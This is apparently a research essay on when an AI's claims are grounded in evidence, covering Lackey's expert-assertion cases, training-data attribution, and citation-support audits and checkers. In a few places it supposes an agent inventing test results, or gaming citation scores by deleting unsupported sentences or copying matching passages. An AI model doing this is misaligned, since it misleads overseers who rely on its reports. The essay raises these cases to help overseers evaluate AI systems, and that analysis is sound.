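*Expert Assertion and Knowledge* (Bird and Hills, 2024) discusses Lackey's case of Matilda, an oncologist with fifteen years' experience. Her patient Derek's scans arrive on her day off, so Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them. Just before Derek's appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only the diagnosis, which is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then gives Derek this diagnosis, and it is correct.

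Lackey grants that Matilda may know the diagnosis, because Nancy is reliable. But Matilda's knowledge is second-hand, since it comes only from Nancy's word, and isolated, since she knows almost nothing else that bears on the diagnosis. Lackey thinks it is wrong for Matilda to state the diagnosis outright, because a patient's oncologist should be able to explain, at least in part, why she thinks he has this cancer and not something else.

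Bird and Hills don't share this intuition. They describe a haematologist, Sarah, whose laboratory sends her only the result when a blood test is straightforward, and the underlying data when it isn't. Rechecking the easy ones would waste her time, and she can surely tell a patient that he is anemic from the result alone. Much of medicine and science works this way. During the COVID-19 pandemic, England's Chief Medical Officer, Chris Whitty, gave the public a lot of information that colleagues had analyzed, and Lackey's rule would have barred him from stating most of it.

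Oddly, the rule would also let Matilda tell Derek, "Nancy knows that you have cancer, and if she knows it, it's true", but not "You have cancer". She could say the first because she isn't an expert on Nancy's track record, so she may repeat what the hospital administrator says about it.

Still, some second-hand experts seem at fault. In another of Lackey's cases, a NASA manager named Smith has neglected the job of monitoring the space shuttle. Congress calls Smith to testify about the *Challenger* disaster. That morning a colleague tells Smith, without explanation, that a seal called an O-ring failed, and Smith repeats this at the hearing. Bird and Hills think Smith lets the committee down because it invited Smith to use expert judgment on exactly this question. They contrast Smith with Jones, an engineer who mentions the *Challenger* O-ring failure in passing while testifying about a planned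 nuclear plant, also on colleagues' word. Jones seems to have done nothing wrong.

They add that the committee chose Smith for technical credentials, which are not evidence that Smith can tell a reliable colleague from one who only sounds reliable. The committee may therefore hear the true cause of the disaster from Smith without being able to know that it is true. If the committee already knew the cause, this problem would disappear, but Smith would still have broken the understanding on which the committee invited the testimony.

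Carter and Gordon (2011), in *Norms of Assertion*, argue that the speakers in Lackey's cases lack a kind of understanding rather than knowledge. This seems plausible for Matilda, because Derek will want to know how large the tumor is and whether it could be something else, and she can't tell him. Much of the problem with her position concerns the next answer, as it did for the driver at the first fork.

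Lackey's other case is Stella, a devoutly Christian teacher who believes in creationism on faith. Stella recognizes that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her, and thinks a teacher should present what the evidence best supports. She therefore tells her fourth-grade class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, though she doesn't believe it. Lackey calls this a selfless assertion. Tebben reports in *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm* that many philosophers agree that Stella does nothing wrong.

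Turri disputes the description of Stella in *Selfless assertions* (2015). In four experiments, participants judged that characters like her believe, and even know, what they assert. Most did so even when the story said outright that the character didn't believe it. Tebben objects that Lackey stipulates Stella's disbelief in evolution as part of the story, so people who reject that part are judging a different case.

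Turri has also suggested that Stella is only speaking for her school, as an advertising writer speaks for a toothpaste company. Tebben answers with the case of Bruno, whose depression makes him believe that his life will be miserable. Bruno can see that his family and job point to a happy future. Speaking only for himself and trying to tell his wife the truth, he tells her that his future will be happy.

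If Lackey and Tebben are right about Stella, the basis of what someone says can differ from the basis of what they believe. Stella's belief is based on faith, but her lesson is based on the fossil record and other scientific evidence. Her students have no reason to complain, because the lesson would presumably change if the evidence did. Derek has more reason to complain than Stella's students do, even though Matilda believes every word she says to him.

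### Puppets who are always right

At about age four, children start to consider how someone got a right answer. Shiri Einav and Elizabeth Robinson tested this in *When Being Right Is Not Enough* (2011). The Association for Psychological Science's *Four Year Olds Know That Being Right is Not Enough* describes their experiment, in which a child showed two puppets pictures of familiar animals, such as a cow and an elephant. Both puppets named every animal correctly, but one always got help from a teddy bear. The researchers then took the teddy bear away, gave the child a picture of a mongoose, and asked which puppet could name it.

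Three-year-olds chose the two puppets equally often, while four- and five-year-olds tended to choose the one that had answered without help. In a second experiment, four-year-olds were also more likely to believe what the unaided puppet told them.

Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger (2018), in *Success does not imply knowledge*, point out that the children may have had simpler reasons. The helped puppet fell silent when asked for a name and said it wanted help, which are signs of ignorance in themselves. The children may also have credited Ted with the right answers, and so never thought of the helped puppet as accurate.

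Their own experiments removed these clues. The experimenter put a toy animal under each of three cups and explained that one of two puppets had peeked under them earlier. For two of the cups, one puppet named the animal before lifting the cup, and the other named it after. Both were right every time and differed only in the order of these actions.

Of 32 four- and five-year-olds, 72% picked the puppet that had correctly predicted the animals as the one that had peeked, and 84% said it would know what was under the third cup. With another 32 children, Aboody and colleagues had the puppets disagree about the third cup and asked nothing about knowledge. Of these children, 75% believed the puppet that had predicted correctly.

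In another version, the experimenter secretly swapped the animal under the third cup, so that neither puppet could know what was there. The five-year-olds split evenly between the puppets, as they should have if they understood why the first puppet had been right. Three-quarters of the four-year-olds still chose the first puppet. But with only 16 children of each age, the difference between the ages could be due to chance.

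These children gave less credit to a puppet that lifted a cup, looked and then reported what it saw, though it had exactly the personal knowledge that Rule 602 requires. Their preference doesn't conflict with a court's, because they were answering a different question. A court wants to know about the cup the witness looked under, and either puppet could testify about the first two cups. The children had to decide whom to ask about a third cup, which only one of the puppets had looked under.

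Similarly, in the Ted experiment, asking Ted was a perfectly reliable method, and the helped puppet lost it only because the researchers took Ted away. That breaks Goldman and Olsson's second condition, that the method will still be available. An agent that has to open the log to learn about last night's tests is much like the helped puppet, except that the log will usually still be available tomorrow.

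## What could count as a language model's own evidence?

An agent that has read last night's log has evidence in a fairly ordinary sense. But a language model also makes many claims without consulting any source. It is less obvious what those claims are based on, or whether a model has beliefs that could be based on anything.

### Six places a claim can come from

| Origin of the claim | In the example of the nightly tests | Nearest human case |
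|---|---|---|
| Tool result | The agent runs the tests and reads the result | A witness who saw the event |
| Document in view | It reads a colleague's note that the tests passed | A witness repeating what someone told them |
| The user's word | It repeats the manager's remark that everything looked fine | The same, except that the person who said it is also the one asking |
| Inference | It sees 200 results in the log, none of them a failure, and concludes that all the tests passed | A witness's opinion, or an expert's |
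| Trained-in knowledge | It recalls how such test suites usually turn out | An expert's general learning |
| Guess | It says yes because it has to say something | A witness who wasn't looking |

Results from tools that measure something come closest to perception, because the state of the software determines what the agent reads. A search tool fetches what a person wrote, so its results belong with the documents.

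An agent reading a document is like Ben, who heard Ann say that the light was red. It can report what the document states, but it relies on the writer for whether the statement is true. This is often good enough, since many questions are about what a document contains. If the question is whether the tests passed, the agent should open the log instead of relying on a colleague's note.

Most answers have more than one origin. To understand "0 failed" in a log, a model needs knowledge of English and of test logs from its training. Knowledge from training therefore helps cause nearly every answer, and an overseer needs to know whether the log also made a difference.

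### Why an expert is a better comparison than an eyewitness

A model perceived none of the events its training text describes. If an overseer applied Rule 602 strictly, the model couldn't state that Berlin is the capital of Germany or that water boils at 100°C at sea level. It could report only its tool results and the wording of the documents and messages in its context. The rule would restrict people nearly as much, since they also learned most of what they know from others, and courts make an exception for experts partly for this reason.

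Trained-in knowledge resembles an expert's learning. An engineer who knows how traffic signals fail probably can't say which lecture or manual taught them each fact. But the engineer in the earlier example also studied the records of the signal at that crossing, because they couldn't tell from general knowledge what color the light was that day.

In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) explains what general learning lacks. A laboratory might produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" with a calibrated instrument, and a language model might produce it because such numbers are typical of laboratory reports. The sentence means the same in both cases and could be true in both. But if the amount of lead had been different, the instrument would probably have given a different number, and the model would not have.

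Reynolds describes the instrument's connection to the facts as live. The model's connection is at best inherited from people, who corrected many errors in the text before the model learned from it. Once training ends, a change in the world can affect the model's answers only if a document, a tool or a user supplies the new information. So what a model learned in training can be a good basis for answers about stable, general facts, but it is a poor basis for answers about recent events.

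### How training loses the source

At each step of training, a program adjusts the model's weights to make the text that actually comes next in a passage slightly more likely. It doesn't record which passage changed which weight, and later passages change the same weights again. If a thousand web pages state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, each slightly changes the same set of weights.

People also forget their sources, and Goldman's account allows a belief to rest on a reason the person has forgotten. By that standard, trained-in knowledge can have a good basis even if nobody can identify it. But an overseer has to identify the basis to check it. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, call finding the training data that most influenced an output "a fundamental open problem".

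One approach uses influence functions, which estimate how much worse a model would predict an answer if one passage had been missing from its training. Retraining the model without each passage in turn would cost far too much, so the method works from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the basic formula as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where z is the training passage, z′ is the answer, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which a change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. The score is high if learning the passage and learning the answer would move the weights in similar directions. H measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction, so dividing by it gives less weight to directions in which the rest of the training data holds the weights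 firmly in place. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true, and researchers can only approximate H for a large model.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the passages that score highly are relevant to the answer. They trained a small model on 4.8 billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) from Wikipedia, then trained a second model without the sentences from which the first had most likely learned its facts. For Warsaw and Poland, they removed every sentence that named both, plus sentences that named only one if that name was fairly uncommon.

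Of the 3,221 facts that its training text covered reasonably well, the first model got about 660 right. The second model still got about 400 of those 660 right. It also got about 160 right that the first had got wrong, probably because deleting a name like Warsaw removes a plausible wrong answer to questions about other capitals. So deleting the obvious sources of a fact often fails to remove it from the model.

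This left 261 facts that the first model knew and the second didn't. For these, at most 26% of the ten highest-scoring sentences named both halves of the fact. With one of the better methods, 66% of the top sentences named only one half, for example Paris but not France. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." This fragment may have helped cause the answer that Buenos Aires is the capital of Argentina, but it gives no reason to accept that answer. The models were small and each was trained only once, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar problem in much larger models, where documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring only 30–55% of the time.

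Redundancy makes the task harder. If a thousand pages state the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each page gets a small score even though the model learned the fact from them together.

Another approach is to search a model's training data for word-for-word matches with its answer. The system described in *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of the training data in about 4.5 seconds. For the model's claim that the Space Needle dates from the 1962 World's Fair, the system found the exact words in several training documents and provided a link to the original web page.

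This helps the reader check the claim, but Liu and colleagues warn that a match is neither a cause of the answer nor a citation for it. The model might have written the same sentence without seeing that page. The search also misses sources that the model has reworded. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming variables in code breaks up the matches, so the true source no longer ranks first for longer passages.

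Tracing a stock phrase to a stage of training is easier than tracing a fact to a document. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) searched the training data of two families of open models for chatbots' standard denials of consciousness. The denials were almost absent from the enormous body of general text but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers added afterwards. This is good evidence that the denials come from the developers' choice of examples.

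All these methods need the training data, which many developers keep secret.

### Answering without the documents

Researchers can test whether a model needs a document by withholding it, even if they know nothing about the model's training. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,250 questions about 800 PDF files. People wrote the questions and had to make each one answerable from the files alone. One asks for Minnesota's total excess revenue from building permits between 2014 and 2019. Given only the questions, six frontier models answered between 9.1% (Claude Haiku) and 15.2% (GPT-5) correctly, with an average of 11.2%.

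About 3 points of that average came from questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no, and the paper attributes these points to chance. It attributes the remaining 8 to memory, since the files are public and the models may have seen them in training. This split is rough because it depends only on the type of question, so a remembered "yes" counts as chance and a good guess at an open question counts as memory.

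A better sign of memory is that a model knows something it couldn't easily work out. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, hid one wrong option in each of 513 multiple-choice questions from a public test and asked six models to fill it in. Five models reproduced the exact wording 13–21% of the time, and the sixth never did. Even an exact match isn't conclusive, because some wrong options are predictable, such as the missing number in a regular series.

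How well a model can answer without the relevant data depends heavily on the subject. Zhang and Li's agents still answered most questions about biological datasets correctly without that data. Textbooks explain which genes identify which cells, but few cover building permits in Minnesota.

A low score without the documents shows that a model couldn't have answered most of the questions from memory. For the 11% it could answer with or without the documents, finding out what it relied on requires testing whether it used them.

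### Does a model have beliefs?

Philosophers define the basing relation for beliefs, so if a language model has no beliefs, its claims can't have a basis in this sense.

Interpretationism is the view that a system has a belief if we can predict its behavior well by assuming that it is rational and has that belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well this works on 500 cases from each of three areas. The model judged whether a patient should be tested for chronic kidney disease, judged whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and predicted the results of social science experiments.

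Smolin and Wilder asked the model 16 different questions about each case. In some they asked for a probability, and in others they asked for a decision or offered a bet. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. The predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time for the strongest models and much less often for weaker ones, where chance would be 50%.

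So a strong model seems to have something stable that works like a degree of belief. The experiment doesn't show what that belief is based on. A model that judged every patient by age alone could be just as consistent as one that weighed the whole medical record. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) looked at evidence more directly, in older models. Those models were confident and accurate when given true evidence, but irrelevant evidence wrongly lowered their confidence.

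Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's degree of belief changes as it reasons, so it can be more useful to ascribe a belief to a single run than to the model in general. This suits an overseer, because the documents are in the model's context only during a run.

Other researchers doubt that models have beliefs in any deeper sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that there is no strong evidence that AI systems have genuine intentionality, the property of being about something. It discusses the philosopher Grindrod's view that a model's words are about the world because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. According to the review, even if Grindrod is right about the words, that doesn't justify ascribing mental properties to the model.

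### Right actions and wrong explanations

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) argues that the outputs of language models "systematically lack proper basing relations". The argument concerns whether a model's actions follow from its explanations, and it doesn't depend on models having beliefs.

In two tasks, a model (mainly Claude Opus 4.5) read some measurements, stated a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose a change, and saw the result. It repeated this ten times. In one task, it tried to speed up ten small programs by choosing among 12 changes to how a compiler turns source code into machine code. The measurements gave only indirect signs of what was happening inside the processor. In the other task, it tuned the training of a small image-recognition network by choosing among 24 changes to the settings, or hyperparameters, and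 could see the network's errors directly.

| Task | The change improved the result | The explanation matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 72% | 41% |
| Hyperparameters | 60% | 90% |

At least 31% of the compiler changes therefore worked even though their explanations were wrong. For one program, the model predicted that its change would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor can't find data in its fast memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22%.

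In the hyperparameter task, at least 30% of the changes failed even though the explanation was right. In one round, the model correctly identified a new training method as the cause of unstable training. It then enabled gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradients used to update the weights, but the network's loss on held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

The figures don't establish Chacón Sartori's conclusion that the "because of" relation between explanation and action is missing in both tasks. If a prediction of fewer cache misses led the model to choose its change to the program, it acted on its hypothesis, even though the hypothesis was false. In the other task, the model's diagnosis may well have guided its choice of gradient clipping, which is a standard remedy for unstable training. A doctor who correctly diagnoses an infection and prescribes an antibiotic that doesn't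 work has still acted on the diagnosis.

To find out whether the explanation guided the action, a researcher would have to change the explanation and see whether the model chose differently, much as McCain's definition requires. Chacón Sartori didn't do this. Smolin and Wilder's results also suggest some connection, because strong models' stated probabilities are a good guide to their decisions, though the probabilities and the decisions could have a common cause.

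Chacón Sartori acknowledges several other limits. The measure of whether an explanation was right could be off by 10–15 percentage points, because a measurement can change as predicted for an unrelated reason. The tasks also differed in ways besides how much the model could observe, including the number of options and the amount of reliable advice about each task in the training text. In a further test on the compiler programs, the average success rate never exceeded about 33%, and it is unclear how this fits with the 72% in the main result.

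### Is a model a witness?

Many philosophers deny that a machine can give testimony. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three reasons. The first is that a witness must intend to tell someone something. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated station announcements "fake testimony" for this reason, although she accepts that a traveler can reasonably believe them. The second is that a witness must be responsible for what they say. Sanford Goldberg points out that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or the way we used it, not the computer. The third is that testimony involves trust that can be betrayed, and on this view a machine can fail but can't betray anyone's trust.

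Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take the point about intentions further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a model's words have no literal meaning, because literal meaning requires certain intentions behind the words. They still think people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from these words.

Freiman proposes a separate category, AI-testimony. The output must state something, the system must generate and deliver it with no other human directly involved, and it must seem to the listener like something a human would say. None of these conditions concerns where the content came from, so an agent that invented its test results would give AI-testimony just as much as one that ran the tests.

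In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) doubts that new definitions help much with practical questions, such as when to rely on an AI. Bell suggests reasoning about AI systems as if they were human witnesses, while checking that they resemble witnesses in the respects that matter to the question. People already do something like this. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that when an AI gives the date of the Battle of Hastings, we may look for corroboration and consider how far to trust it on that subject, as we would with a person.

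A reliabilist can set most of this dispute aside, because reliabilism judges a process by whether it usually produces truths. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that models come close to meeting this standard, because they reliably pass on information that people have already justified. But Hila thinks knowledge also requires a grasp of why a claim is true, which models lack. On this view, a model is rather like Matilda, the oncologist who could give her patient the right diagnosis but not explain it. Unlike Matilda, a model can usually produce an explanation when asked, but Hila could reply that the model is passing on the explanation too.

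### What needs beliefs, and what needs only causes

An overseer can do most of what the proposal requires without settling whether models have beliefs. The overseer has to judge whether a log supports the claim that the tests passed, which depends on what the log and the claim mean to a reader, and whether the log caused the model to make that claim. McCain's two kinds of cause also apply to things without beliefs, such as the fire in his example, and his conditions still make sense if we replace "belief" with "answer". The log must be able to change the answer, must have made a difference this time, and must have been enough to produce the answer without the manager's hint.

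An answer can also have a basis that doesn't depend on the speaker's beliefs, as the creationist teacher Stella's lesson on evolution did.

A purely causal test accepts some bad cases. A page about Berlin's nightlife might lead a model to name Berlin as the capital just because the word appears there. Ye would rule this out by requiring the model to believe that the page supports the answer. An overseer can instead require the page to support the answer as well as cause it, whatever the model believes. A model could still pass this test if it answers yes because the log is long, regardless of what the log contains. The overseer could catch this, again without requiring any belief, by changing the results in the log while keeping its length the same.

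Accusations of lying seem to require beliefs, because a liar says what they believe to be false. If an agent without beliefs invented a test result, it wouldn't be lying. Doxastic justification requires beliefs by definition, and credit seems to require at least an agent who can deserve it. An overseer who marks down a lucky guess because it deserves no credit therefore assumes more about the agent than one who marks it down because guesses often turn out wrong.

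However, scoring the basis for its own sake doesn't always depend on credit. The manager wanted a report of what the tests showed. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees doesn't report the temperature, even in a room that is 20 degrees, and we can want a working one without thinking that thermometers have beliefs.

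## How is it checked that a source supports an AI's claim?

An overseer can check whether a source supports a claim without knowing how the AI produced its answer, because support depends only on what the claim and the source mean to a reader. The overseer splits the answer into claims, pairs each claim with the passages it cites, and asks a person or a model whether those passages support it. Recent audits of AI search and research tools found that anywhere from about 6% to more than 40% of claims were unsupported, though part of that variation comes from differences between the checkers.

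### From answer to verdict

Splitting a sentence into claims matters because a source may support only part of it. "The suite ran 200 tests and none failed" makes two claims, and a log might confirm only one of them. Matching a claim to its source can be awkward because the citation isn't always next to the claim. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of errors in AI research reports, the people checking a sentence also had to look for its citations in earlier sentences and in the list of sources at the end.

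The usual check is whether the source passage entails the claim, meaning that a reader who accepted the passage would have to accept the claim too. Entailment is stricter than support in general. For example, a history of passing runs gives some support to the claim that last night's tests passed, but doesn't entail it.

Checking that a quotation appears word for word in the source isn't enough, because the source may still not support the whole claim. In *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions about long past conversations. It first writes notes, each containing a claim and a quotation from the conversation. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the notes, about 99% of the quotations were accurate, but only an estimated 67% of the claims followed fully from their sources. Most of the other claims had the main fact right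 but added a detail, often a date, that the source didn't establish.

### Citation recall and precision

Rashkin and colleagues gave human judges a common standard in a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources. Roughly, a statement passes if one could accurately put "According to this source" in front of it. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the check in a benchmark called ALCE. Their judge was a natural language inference model, which is a program trained to decide whether one text entails another. They defined two scores:

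- **Citation recall** is the share of sentences that their sources fully support. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, read together, entail it. Otherwise it scores 0.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that contribute something. A citation scores 0 if its sentence has a recall of 0. It also scores 0 if its passage doesn't entail the sentence alone and the sentence's other passages entail it without help. Otherwise it scores 1.

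Suppose an agent writes three sentences about last night's tests.

| Sentence | Cited passages | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 tests passed last night. | Last night's log; a colleague's note that the run had started | 1 | 1, 0 |
| The run took 40 minutes, twice as long as the night before. | Last night's log; the previous night's log | 1 | 1, 1 |
| The new database slowed it down. | A release note announcing the new database | 0 | 0 |

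The log entails the first sentence by itself, so the colleague's note adds nothing. The second sentence makes a comparison that the two logs support only together, so both citations count. The release note shows that there was a new database, but not that it slowed anything down. Two of the three sentences are supported, so recall is 67%, and three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%.

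Deleting the third sentence would raise recall to 100% and precision to 75%, even if the database really was to blame. An AI could also copy out the best-matching passage and cite it. Gao and colleagues found that this produces almost perfect citation scores. ALCE also scores fluency and correctness to guard against this.

ALCE gives a sentence no credit for partial support. Some later methods therefore score individual claims, and some use a general language model as the judge, according to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025).

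### Five conditions that one score can hide

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, separates five conditions that people often treat as the same when discussing citations. The examples here all concern the claim that last night's tests passed.

| Condition | What the overseer asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation presence | Does the claim cite anything? | It cites a page |
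| Relevance | Is the source about the right subject? | The page describes the test suite |
| Support | Does the source give good reason to accept the claim? | The log lists 200 passes and no failures |
| Contradiction | Does a source conflict with the claim? | The log lists a failure |
| Omission | Did the answer leave out relevant evidence that was available? | The agent had a second log, which lists a failure, and ignored it |

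The easiest check is whether an answer cites any sources. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers about mental health, 83 of 1,140 answers had no citations. ChatGPT produced 55 of them.

Relevance is easy to mistake for support. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) had six language models judge 624 citations for both relevance and support. The models disagreed about relevance on 263 citations and about support on 115. The disagreements about relevance usually arose because some models marked a source as irrelevant when it was on the right topic but had the facts wrong.

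Models make the opposite mistake when they write. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), models received a set of papers and described how closely each one matched a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a paper was a near match. The models were much better at checking these claims than at writing them. They rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and accepted 9 of the 12 right ones, though the sample is small.

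Recall is zero both for a claim that the source contradicts and for one that it doesn't mention, although a contradiction should worry an overseer more. Neither recall nor precision detects omissions, because both are computed only from the passages the answer cites. An agent that cites a log showing no problems and ignores one that shows a problem gets a perfect score on both. In a trial, the opposing lawyer would have a strong reason to produce the missing log.

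### What benchmarks and audits find

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, introduced in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), tests whether a model's answers are supported by a document it is given. The document can be up to 32,000 tokens long, and the model is instructed to answer a request using only that document. An answer fails if it contains a single unsupported claim or is evasive, such as one that explains a fall in revenue by saying that the company "faced challenges". In December 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues) reported results for fifteen models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%.

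Public products have to find their own sources. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results. They estimate that, of the cited statements they could check, 56.7% were supported by the cited pages. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One overview contained advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of its cited pages gave that advice. Among overviews for high-risk questions, 17.6% had no citations, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions.

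*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) gives a more favorable picture of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, partly because it counts more pages as possible support. The study compared each claim with the cited pages and then with every other page the search had returned. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in any of these pages. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14–53% had support only in pages that the answer didn't cite. An overseer who checks only the cited pages would count those claims as unsupported, even though the search had returned supporting pages.

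Deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, also vary in how accurately they cite sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's agent to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes a much larger sample of 98,020 claims, about 11% of which lacked sufficient support.

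The share of AI output found to lack support depends heavily on whether whole responses or individual statements are counted. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which 50–90% of the responses from seven models lacked full support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked full support. Whole responses fail more often because one unsupported claim is enough to fail them. If each claim has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims has a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% chance of full support.

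### Checking the checkers

Most of these rates come from a model acting as judge. Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges for FACTS Grounding with human ratings of 320 answers. People had rated about 79% of the answers as grounded, meaning that the document supported every claim that needed support. The two judges they chose, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, agreed with the human ratings on 76% and 72% of the answers, less than the roughly 79% a judge would reach by calling every answer grounded.

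Such a judge would be useless because it would never catch an ungrounded answer, and Cheng and colleagues chose their judge by a measure that gives grounded and ungrounded answers equal weight. Still, the published figures imply that GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 ungrounded answers but also failed 69 grounded ones, so most of the answers it failed were grounded according to the human ratings.

Other judges also tend to be too strict. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a model and two people each judged whether quotations supported 70 clinical claims. The model agreed with one person on 91% of the claims and with the other on 89%, and was stricter in every disagreement. Agnoli and colleagues' checker agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the other 19, the people found support and the checker didn't, so the researchers adjusted their estimate upward.

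In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators gave the same verdict on 88% of the claims they both labeled. Three model judges agreed with the annotators 80–95% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers on the same AI answers, and the share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. The checkers mostly agreed about which citations were good but not about which to flag. A published error rate therefore means little without the name of the checker, and comparing rates from different audits is risky.

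Goo and colleagues propose a way to use an imperfect checker safely. Suppose people have identified n unsupported citations, and the checker has given each a score for how likely it is to be supported. To miss at most a fraction α of unsupported citations, an overseer sorts these scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at number

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 such citations and α = 0.1, k is 90, so the overseer flags anything that scores no higher than the 90th. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions around the 99 known scores, which gives it at least a 90% chance of being flagged. This holds only if the new citations resemble the ones people labeled. It also puts no limit on false alarms, so with a poor checker the overseer may have to look at nearly everything.

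### Right without support, supported but not right

A model can answer well from memory but have few sources to support the answer. On one set of ALCE questions, ChatGPT's answers contained 40.4% of the expected facts and had a citation recall of 73.6% when it worked from five retrieved passages. When it answered from memory and a search program attached the best-matching passages afterwards, the answers contained almost as many of the expected facts (38.3%), but citation recall fell to 26.7%. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13 points on the part of FACTS that tests knowledge from training, but scored 5 points lower at keeping to a document.

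Li and colleagues scored correctness and support together for four memory systems, including their own, QEMem. A judge model checked every factual claim in the answers to 240 questions against the original conversations. An answer counted as fully grounded only if the conversations supported all its checkable claims. The last two columns are calculated from their published rates.

| System | Correct and fully grounded | Correct but not fully grounded | Fully grounded but not correct |
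|---|---|---|---|
| QEMem | 73.2% | 17.9% | 4.5% |
| SimpleMem | 73.6% | 8.2% | 8.7% |
| MemR³ | 58.9% | 21.1% | 7.5% |
| NEMORI | 55.4% | 23.6% | 6.8% |

An answer can be grounded but not correct if, for example, it names only some of the things the question asked for. Many of the correct but ungrounded answers came with explanations with a wrong date or name. On the full benchmark, QEMem answered 91% of questions correctly and SimpleMem 81%, but the two are level on the joint score.

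Much of the gap between the systems comes from the length of their answers. NEMORI and MemR³ made about five or six claims per answer, while QEMem and SimpleMem made fewer than three. The share of individual claims with support was similar for all four, at 90–93%. NEMORI averaged 4.9 claims per answer, and 91.2% of its claims were supported. If each claim were supported independently at that rate, about 64% of its answers would be fully grounded (0.912⁴·⁹), close to the actual 62%. When the judge considered only the claims that made up the answer itself, the differences between the systems were no longer statistically significant. The joint score therefore penalizes agents for explaining their answers. Claude Opus 4.5 both wrote and judged the answers, which may have made the judging lenient.

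The evidence is mixed on whether source support is a sign of correctness. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 for factual accuracy when the citation beside them supported them and 2.84 when they had no support. But Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well an overview's sources supported it and how accurate it was by physicians' criteria. This may be because they compared whole answers, which a language model graded against physicians' checklists, and the cited pages might never mention the points on those lists. A source can also be wrong. It seems reasonable for an overseer to be more suspicious of an unsupported claim, but not to assume that a well-supported answer is good medical advice.

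### Claims that pass from one agent to another

When several agents share a task, the one that writes the final answer may see only what another agent wrote. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) tested such a chain by passing claims through five stages. The available Wikipedia evidence neither supported nor contradicted these claims. At each stage, a small open model received the previous stage's text and had to write a "concise verified summary", with nothing to verify the claim against.

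A language inference model then checked whether the result entailed the original claim and vice versa. If both were true, the two were equivalent. If the entailment ran only from the result to the original, the chain had added something.

| After five stages | Same model at every stage | Five different models |
|---|---|---|
| Text only: equivalent to the original | 62.7% | 31.3% |
| Text only: kept the claim but added to it | 14.7% | 28.9% |
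| Text only: kept only part of the claim | 3.9% | 6.7% |
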